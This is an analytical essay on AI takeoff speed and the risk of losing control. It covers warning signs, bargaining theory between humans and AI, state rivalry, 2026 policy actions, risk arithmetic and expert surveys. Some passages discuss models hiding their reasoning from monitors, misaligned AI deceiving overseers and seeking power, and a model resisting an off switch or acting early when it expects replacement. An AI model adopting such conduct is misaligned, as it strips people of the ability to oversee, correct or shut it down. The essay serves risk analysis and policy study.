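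The essay reconstructs the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy without fully accepting it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that many people at the company think the safest course is for AGI to arrive soon and for takeoff to be slow. The reason for hurrying is to avoid a "compute overhang", in which companies stop training new models while chips keep accumulating. The next company to start training could then use all those chips at once and make a sudden jump in capabilities. The essay also suggests that a few cautious companies can coordinate more easily now than many companies could later.

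One reader objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Another guessed that a pause might add six months before takeoff and remove three months during it. If so, pausing is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is more than twice as valuable as a month before it. A third reader thought that for alignment research, time during takeoff was ten times as valuable. Nobody has measured how much time a pause would add or remove, or how valuable that time would be. A few countries could also slow chip production, which would reduce the overhang that a pause creates. The argument for a gradual takeoff is therefore much stronger than the argument for starting soon.

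### How gradual growth can hide the danger

Small steps are not automatically safer than one large one, because almost all of the benefit of going slowly comes from what engineers learn along the way. If a company releases fifty models, and each has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. If engineers learn enough from each release to cut the next one's risk by a tenth, the total falls to about 9.5%.

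A gradual process also lacks an obvious moment to stop and check. Physicists calculated whether the first atomic test could ignite the atmosphere, and reviewed whether CERN's largest particle collider could destroy the Earth. Both had a definite start, so people could demand an answer beforehand. A gradual takeoff might consist of hundreds of product launches, with each product only slightly more capable than the previous one, which seemed safe. A good record makes people less careful, much as drivers watch the road less after a year of trouble-free lane-keeping software.

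Gradual growth produces more evidence of danger, but the cost of stopping also rises over time. In the freight example, it rose twentyfold in ten years. Even in a takeoff lasting decades, people might have only a few years when the evidence is convincing and they can still afford to act.

In September 2026, Olson reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies. This could mean that early failures are teaching engineers what to fix, or that people are getting used to them. The total doesn't show which is happening, because it could rise as AI does more work even if the models were behaving better. The number of serious incidents per million hours of AI work would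 be more useful.

People can learn from early failures only if they see them. In December 2026, AISI reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. They increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals. AISI says that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading written reasoning. If this trend continues, the later and more dangerous steps of a gradual takeoff will produce fewer visible warnings than the early ones.

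### Why output figures may warn too late

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Kokotajlo argues that output is nonetheless a poor warning sign. He thinks people should watch for the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that it could come years before growth speeds up.

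To raise world output noticeably, AI has to be cheap enough to do millions of jobs, and companies have to redesign products and build factories around it. By contrast, political power might require only one very capable system advising the right faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. A misaligned AI might not need to defeat anyone if it could persuade officials that its safety training had worked, when many respected people already believed it had. Rival governments might also keep their best AI for military use, so little of it would reach the market.

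Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical example. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still close to its ancient trend, and growth did not really pick up until the nineteenth century. Someone in Mexico who relied on world output for warning would have learned of the danger about three centuries after the Spanish arrived. Kokotajlo warns against leaning heavily on such comparisons, and he accepts that output might also accelerate well before people lose control. His argument shows only that the acceleration and the loss of control can be far apart in time.

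The Mexicans had other signs, such as the ships. An industrial explosion should also be visible before it affects total output, because machinery, metals and construction have to expand first. Power companies order turbines and transformers years before they generate extra electricity, and data centres apply early for grid connections. Chip makers have to build factories, which satellites can photograph, and buy lithography machines from very few suppliers. Orders for motors, gearboxes and machine tools would be early signs of growth in robot production.

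The most useful warning sign would be the share of new robots that goes to factories making more robots. A million robots working in robot factories and mines would help produce the next million sooner, whereas a million in nursing homes would not start a self-reproducing industry. Purchases of chips and electricity are a more ambiguous sign, since companies already buy enormous amounts of both to serve ordinary customers.

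These signs have two serious limitations. A software intelligence explosion uses existing chips, so satellites might show nothing unusual until it was nearly over. Photographs of a factory also can't show whether its owners could still remove the AI that runs it.

### Why a side that is losing power may fight

Speed also affects whether people respond to a threat by bargaining or by fighting. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so both would usually prefer some division to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to agree on one. Part of his answer is the commitment problem: even if a deal suits both sides today, a side that expects to become stronger cannot credibly promise to honour it later.

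Imagine an incumbent power and a rising one, dividing a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war costs each side 0.1, and whoever wins it in the first period takes both prizes. The incumbent has an 80% chance of winning now, so fighting now is worth

0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5

Suppose the incumbent's chance of winning will fall to 30% in the second period. The rising side could then expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, so it would never accept less than 0.6 of the second prize. That leaves at most 0.4 for the incumbent. Even if the rising side gives up the whole first prize, peace is worth at most 1.4 to the incumbent, so the incumbent fights.

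If the incumbent's chance of winning will fall only to 70%, the rising side can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a later war. The incumbent can then keep up to 0.8 of the second prize, which makes peace worth up to 1.8 to it, so a deal exists. No deal exists if its chance will fall below 40%.

In the first case, a deal giving the incumbent 1.6 in total and the rising side 0.4 would leave both better off than war, which gives the rising side only 0.3. But the incumbent would have to receive at least 0.6 of its 1.6 in the second period, when the rising side would be strong enough to refuse. The two sides therefore fight even though neither has misjudged the other's strength or intentions.

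A slower shift can prevent this war even if the incumbent ends up just as weak. Suppose the same total prize comes in ten instalments of 0.2, and the incumbent's chance of winning falls from 80% to 30% in nine equal steps. Fighting at the start is still worth 1.5 to the incumbent. But the rising side now gains less than six percentage points at a time, so the incumbent can collect several instalments while it is still strong. The best peaceful deal is worth about 1.59 to the incumbent, and neither side would gain by attacking at any later step.

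Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power also explain wars over strategic territory and wars in which striking first is a big advantage. For two patient sides facing one permanent shift, bargaining fails if

D > d/(1 − d)

where D is the fall in the declining side's chance of winning and d is the share of everything at stake that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy a tenth, a fall of about 11 percentage points is enough to cause it. If it would destroy a fifth, the fall has to exceed 25 points. If it would destroy half, no shift is large enough.

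Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even without attacking Germany, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and it could not have credibly promised not to. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk war. He adds that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength, as European powers did when they let their rivals make compensating gains.

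### Whether people and AI could make a deal

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to misaligned AI systems with roughly human-level power, with people as the declining side. People might offer to leave the systems running in return for good behaviour, but they would have little reason to trust the systems' promise if the systems were about to become much more capable. Goldstein considers sudden jumps in ability especially dangerous because they leave the declining side less time to find allies, strengthen itself or reach an understanding.

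Some disputes would be hard to settle by compromise because the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. An AI that accepts an off switch weakens its position in every later negotiation, as do people who let an AI improve itself. Goldstein adds that the two sides might disagree about who would win a war, because AI's abilities are hard to measure and humans and AIs have never fought one. They might also struggle to keep a war limited. Armies sometimes spare each other's cities because both sides have cities to lose, but AI may have none.

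Goldstein's main remedy for shifting power is to cap the growth of AI's abilities and stop AI from improving AI. Other proposals include giving AI property rights, so that it gains more from trade, and giving it a territory such as Antarctica, so that both sides have a clear border to respect. Property rights and territory might make war less likely, but they would also give a misaligned AI the initial resources that a takeover requires.

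Readers of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a forum post that introduces the paper, doubted that AI would be a party to any bargain. One pointed out that neither AI nor humanity is a unified side. Goldstein replied that AI systems only need to act together well enough to compete with states. But as the evidence on AI copies suggests, nobody has shown that models from rival companies would do so. Another reader expected an AI disaster to resemble a hurricane or an asteroid, with nobody to negotiate with.

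Goldstein assumes that human-level power covers a wide range of abilities, but a third objection, from a reader, is that the range might be narrow. The bargaining theory stops applying once one side is overwhelmingly stronger, just as people do not bargain with ants. AI might pass through the human-level range in weeks if takeoff is very fast, or stay there for decades if it is very gradual, though power would then shift slowly enough for deals to last. The commitment problem is therefore most dangerous between these extremes, when AI improves too quickly for promises to hold but not so quickly that resistance is pointless.

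AI might also be better than states at keeping promises. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers AI agents that bind themselves with constraints the other side can verify, for instance by handing decisions to a successor. If people could verify such a constraint, much of the commitment problem would disappear, but AISI's findings on monitoring suggest that they can't yet. People would have trouble binding themselves too, because a company that promised to leave a model alone could still retrain it. A model that expected to be replaced would itself be the side losing power, and might therefore act early.

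"War" here may not be as bad as it sounds, because people's best move may be to shut down a dangerous system while they still can. The more they depend on AI, the less attractive that move becomes. If people would lose 0.6 from a shutdown instead of 0.1, acting now is worth only 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 to them. They would do just as well by keeping all of the first prize and none of the second. A society that relied heavily on AI might therefore avoid a conflict by giving up control peacefully, which is how gradual disempowerment could end.

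### When the rival is another state

States could face the same problem with one another, even if every AI obeyed its owners. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence, mainly because a state close to building it could not credibly promise to share its gains. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might attack to deny a rival the advantages of advanced AI. An attack on a data centre is much easier to imagine than a war between humanity and AI, and it requires only that leaders believe the balance of power is about to shift.

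*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents opposing views on whether speed makes such an attack more likely. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage answers that racing makes companies and states cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, but states that expect a decisive weapon have strong reasons to hide their progress.

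In the same collection, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons limit how much power AI can shift. Even a state with far better AI could not count on destroying all of a rival's missiles, because it could never test the attack properly and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks. A state that fell behind would still be very dangerous to invade. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so they might strike if they wrongly thought a rival was about to neutralise their missiles.

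*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that bids for dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive attack in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In 2026, the research organisation RAND published "AGI Rideout", a strategy for protecting the US from AI-driven conflict without restricting the pace of AI. A state can build resilience without trusting anyone, but resilience would do little about a misaligned AI inside the state's own laboratories.

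### What governments and laboratories did in 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had stated that it created no licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

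The withdrawal shows that a government can quickly interrupt the sale of a model when it has a suitable law. But it is weak evidence that a government could control an intelligence explosion, because withdrawing a model from sale does not by itself stop its developer from using it for research. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders had little basis for judging it.

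Chan and colleagues concentrate on what happens inside the companies, where the most capable systems come into use first. They say that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal AI research or do not specify what companies should report. They suggest requiring companies to report:

- how much of their research AI does, and how fast algorithms are improving
- how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI researchers, which would improve the uncertain estimates of r
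- who oversees the AI, how they decide to give it more work, and what has gone wrong

Independent auditors or government evaluators might also test systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company permanently, as resident inspectors already do at American nuclear power stations. Chan and colleagues also suggest preparing ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres and to verify future agreements on the pace of progress.

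The most direct measure they ask governments to consider is a limit on how far capabilities may rise within a given period. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* notes that OpenAI's leaders once suggested something similar. In the bargaining example, such a limit would turn one large loss of power into nine small ones. It would also give people time to study each new system before the next arrived.

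Enforcing the limit would be hard. A regulator would have to express "capability" as a number, and a company could stay under the limit by keeping its best model private or letting it do badly on the official test. Inspectors would therefore need to be in place before the limit took effect. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could misuse such powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

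On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law. Starting with international principles makes sense if countries fear losing business to one another, but it would be slow, while at OpenAI the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finished unaided doubled in the seven months before October 2026.

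### Matching measures to routes

No single measure covers every route, partly because people would have to look for the danger in different places.

| Route | Early sign | Measures that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | AI doing a rising share of research inside a company | Compulsory reporting, resident inspectors, limits on capability growth set in advance |
| Self-reproducing industry | Robots going into factories that make robots | Permits for land and power, off switches that people operate by hand |
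| A compounding lead | One company or state pulling away in chips or private models | Competition law, chip controls, agreements between states |
| Many human-level AIs | Unexplained use of computing, agents coordinating without instructions | Identity checks on customers, separate monitoring systems, plans for shutting down data centres |
| Transfer without a seizure | A rising cost of working without AI | Regular drills, trained human staff, several unrelated suppliers |

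Some of these measures work against one another. Spreading AI widely makes it harder for one company or country to outgrow the rest, but then a limit on capability growth has to constrain many more developers. Chip controls keep the number of developers small enough to manage, but they could also help the country that imposes them pull ahead. A limit on capability growth does almost nothing to prevent a slow transfer of control, because companies can hand over more decisions every year to models that have stopped improving.

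Preparing to switch AI off is useful on nearly every route to takeover. People would need to control the power supply, know which services would fail first and keep enough trained staff to run them. These preparations would also discourage an AI from trying to bargain with threats, but they work poorly against one that has already copied itself to computers nobody is watching. An electricity company could practise by running its grid without AI for a week each year. The drill would cost money even in years when nothing went wrong, so few companies would hold one unless their competitors had to do the same.

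## Estimating the risk when the speed is unknown

Nobody knows how fast takeoff will be, so an estimate of the chance that people lose control of AI has to cover several speeds. For each speed, multiply its probability by the risk if it happens, then add up the results:

P(loss of control) = Σ P(speed) × P(loss of control given that speed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of an intelligence explosion, a 20% risk of losing control if one happens and a 5% risk if it doesn't. The total is

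0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.095

or 9.5%. Someone who then learns that no explosion will happen should lower the estimate to 5%, not to zero.

The table keeps the first two numbers and varies the risk without an explosion.

| Risk without an explosion | Total risk | Share of the total that disappears if there is no explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 100% |
| 1% | 6.7% | 85% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 47% |
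| 10% | 13% | 23% |
| 20% | 20% | 0% |

Two people who agree completely about the future of AI research could still get totals at opposite ends of this table, which differ more than threefold. Disagreement about how likely an explosion is matters less here. With the original risks of 20% with an explosion and 5% without one, a 10% chance of an explosion gives a total of 6.5%, and a 50% chance gives 12.5%.

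The estimate may need more than two speeds. Suppose the 70% splits into a 30% chance of a takeoff lasting a few years, with a 10% risk, and a 40% chance of one lasting decades, with a 1.25% risk. The total risk is still 9.5%, but learning that takeoff will last a few years now raises the estimate slightly, to 10%, even though it rules out an explosion. The commitment problem gives some reason to expect this pattern, because it is most dangerous at intermediate speeds.

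Evidence about speed can also change the other numbers. If AI research stalls because AI is bad at judging which experiments are worth running, the same poor judgement would probably make it worse at running companies or hiding from investigators, so the 5% should fall too. If research stalls for lack of chips, existing AI is as capable as before, so the 5% should hardly change.

### Two ways to miscount

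Forecasters often estimate the risk at a given speed by describing how a takeover might happen. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is misaligned and seeks power. If it does, it has five routes to control, each with an independent 50% chance of working.

Someone who examines only one route gets 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Someone who works out 10% for each route and adds them gets 50%, which is impossible, because all five routes need misaligned AI and there is only a 20% chance of that. The correct figure is

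0.2 × (1 − 0.5^5) ≈ 0.194

or about 19%. If the same defences would block several routes, the routes are no longer independent, and the total falls somewhere between 10% and 19%.

The first mistake is easy to make with a detailed story. If a story has six steps and each is 60% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story is less than 5% likely. That estimate is fair for the story but leaves out every other way to reach the same ending. People may also underestimate how likely the later steps are. An AI that has already deceived its monitors and acquired money is probably unusually capable, so it is more likely than average to succeed at the next step.

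### Power-seeking without an explosion

In *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of the philosophical debate, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini separate two arguments that people often treat as one. The first is that AI systems with goals of their own are likely to seek power, because money, computing resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. The second is that human-level AI will soon improve itself far beyond human ability.

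They give three reasons why an AI that sought power might get it: it might be far more capable than people, there might be a great many copies of it, or people might hand it power because it is useful. Only the first would normally involve an intelligence explosion.

The two arguments are connected in two ways. An AI might improve itself to gain power and so start an intelligence explosion. Or people might start one for profit or military advantage and end up with a very capable AI that seeks power. Peter Salib disputes the first possibility. He argues that an AI might avoid self-improvement as dangerous if it couldn't control the goals of its improved successor. Even if Salib is right, companies could still start an explosion.

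Joe Carlsmith's case for worrying about AI is mostly about power-seeking. Carlsmith argues that systems able to plan towards goals will be very useful, so companies will have strong reasons to build them, and competition will push companies to deploy them before they are safe. Bales and colleagues report that Carlsmith puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%. Carlsmith intended the analysis to cover fast and slow takeoffs, and wrote part of it to answer people who think we are safe unless a single system suddenly becomes superintelligent. Much of the argument fits a slower takeoff better, because it concerns decisions to deploy AI and attempts to correct it, and a very fast takeoff would leave little time for either.

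David Thorstad criticizes the self-improvement argument. Thorstad expects the rapid growth in AI's abilities to level off, and finds too little support for two assumptions behind the best-known philosophical arguments for an explosion. David Chalmers assumes that as machines become smarter, their ability to design machines improves to the same degree. Bostrom assumes that improving AI will not become much harder as it advances. Progress has sped up since Thorstad first argued this in 2022, which counts against an early slowdown but doesn't show how long the acceleration can last.

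Bales and colleagues think neither side has made a fully convincing case. They question whether intelligence is a quantity that can grow in proportion to something else. We may be able to rank minds without being able to say one is twice as intelligent as another, as geologists rank minerals by which ones scratch the others. (The models that estimate r avoid this problem by measuring software efficiency, which has units.) They also defend Chalmers's assumption by suggesting that a gain in intelligence might produce a matching gain in design ability only after years of trial and error. This makes the assumption more plausible, but progress that slow would hardly be an explosion.

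Thorstad and Carlsmith could therefore both be right. Thorstad gives reasons to think an explosion is less likely, while Carlsmith argues that the risk is substantial at either speed. Thorstad also doubts that the overall risk is large, but that conclusion needs a separate argument against the claim that AI systems will seek power.

### Seven stories and an early survey

In 2021, the AI risk researchers Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin sorted seven published takeover scenarios by whether AI's abilities jump suddenly and whether one AI system or many take control.

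| | One AI takes control | Many AI systems take control |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | "Brain in a box", the best-known scenario from *Superintelligence* | Critch's "flash economy", in which several systems become superintelligent within months |
| No sudden jump | Kokotajlo's soft takeoff | Both stories in Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*; a later Christiano story in which AI learns to fool the people and sensors that check its work; Critch's production web |

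Five of the seven scenarios involve no sudden jump. Writers can therefore describe a takeover without one, but we can't judge its probability by counting stories, especially when two people wrote five of them. The stories without a jump differ in how much self-improvement they require. In Kokotajlo's, one AI buys more hardware and improves itself until it can defeat everyone, so the ending is much like that of "brain in a box". In Christiano's story of systems that all fail at once, people lose control before any AI has undergone an intelligence explosion.

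Clarke also helped to run the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, about how likely such stories were. In August 2020, the organisers sent it to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, respondents divided the probability among five explanations and "other". The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five explanations, and 20% for "other".

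These medians were similar, but individual researchers disagreed sharply. Each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and nearly two-thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

The average answers were 16% for a single AI that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and 16% and 18% for Christiano's two stories in *What Failure Looks Like*. Respondents therefore assigned about a third of the probability of an AI takeover to the sudden version. But they estimated how likely each story was given a catastrophe, whereas the formula uses the risk of a catastrophe given each speed. Converting one into the other requires knowing how likely the respondents thought an explosion was. If they gave it a 30%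 chance, their answers imply that a takeover is about equally likely with or without one. If they gave it a 10% chance, their answers imply that an explosion makes a takeover about four times as likely. These estimates are rough, because Christiano's stories could include an explosion near the end.

The survey found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the sudden scenario since entering the field. They may have come to doubt that takeoff would be fast, or to think that another catastrophe was likely to happen first.

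These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the survey took place more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Readers of the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also noticed that its definition of an AI catastrophe would include a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI could have prevented. The organisers agreed that they should have made it clearer, and said that the scenarios might overlap.

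### Later surveys and interviews

In a much larger survey in 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals about the total risk. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports that between 41% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave more than a 10% chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment. These answers don't separate the risk by speed. AI Impacts also asked about an intelligence explosion, but described it as a feedback loop lasting less than five years, so an answer could cover a takeoff of a few months or one of four years.

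Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Companies would need time to adopt the machines, but that doesn't easily explain a gap of 69 years. The gap suggests that many respondents don't have a settled view.

Surveys in 2026 found widespread concern. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* found that foreign policy experts disagreed about almost everything, including how widely the best AI will have spread by 2035,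 but nearly all thought governments were failing to keep up. Neither result gives the risk at a particular speed. A researcher might favour slowing development because of a small risk of a very fast takeoff or a large risk of a gradual one.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025: eleven current or former employees of leading AI companies, nine academics and five others. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in sixteen interviews.

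In eighteen interviews, participants said that automated research would make other AI dangers worse. In the formula, an explosion therefore raises the risk along every route, so adding its risk as a separate route would be a mistake.

Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at AI companies. Some academics said their profession rewards criticism, and one said that people who talk about intelligence explosions risk being seen as cranks. A company researcher said that colleagues had seen one objection after another proved false. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have investors to impress. The interviews can't show which group is better calibrated. We also can't infer what most AI researchers think from the 20 out of 25, since Field and colleagues invited 182 people and chose many of them for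 their work on related questions.

*Why They Disagree*, first published in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, uses language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, then compares optimists with pessimists to find where their arguments diverge. On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. These figures are rough because they cover the guests of one podcast and language models decided what counted as a disagreement.

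The AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, disagreed about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. They also disagreed about whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure by using other, well-behaved AI systems. Proof that takeoff will be gradual would settle the first disagreement in LeCun's favour and leave the second unresolved.

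### What a forecasting record can show

It seems sensible to trust forecasters about takeover if they have been right about AI so far. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

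Some of the largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

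But forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for several 2025 benchmarks were close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. According to Todd, most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and GDP by now.

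This record is a reason to take forecasts of rapid progress more seriously. It is weaker evidence for an explosion, because AI can beat every forecast by improving quickly but steadily. Todd's early forecasts were too slow largely because they often fell halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024. If someone raised the chance of an explosion from 30% to 50% because of this record, the total in the original example would rise from 9.5% to 12.5%.

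The forecasting record is much less relevant to the risk at each speed, which depends on how governments, companies and the public respond. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that the best AI forecasters have done worse on politics and culture than on technology. In 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write out their reasoning and the rise of AI assistants, but wrongly predicted a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. *AI 2027* has been roughly right about technical progress, but was wrong that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026.

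No AI takeover has ever happened, so no forecaster has a track record of predicting them. If a forecaster estimates a 5% risk and no takeover happens, that outcome is almost as consistent with a true risk of 1% or 20%. If a takeover does happen, there may be nobody left who can check the forecasts.

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking more conditional questions, such as how AI progress would change under a different policy. The answers would be closer to the formula's inputs, but they are harder to score, because a forecast of what would follow an intelligence explosion can be checked only if one happens, and nobody can then observe what would have happened without it. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting as one of the field's remaining challenges.

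Forecasters could practise on smaller questions that resolve within a year or two, such as whether a company can keep operating if it loses its AI for a week. When Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, its customers faced an unplanned test of this kind for almost three weeks. This was easier than losing AI entirely, because they could switch to other models.
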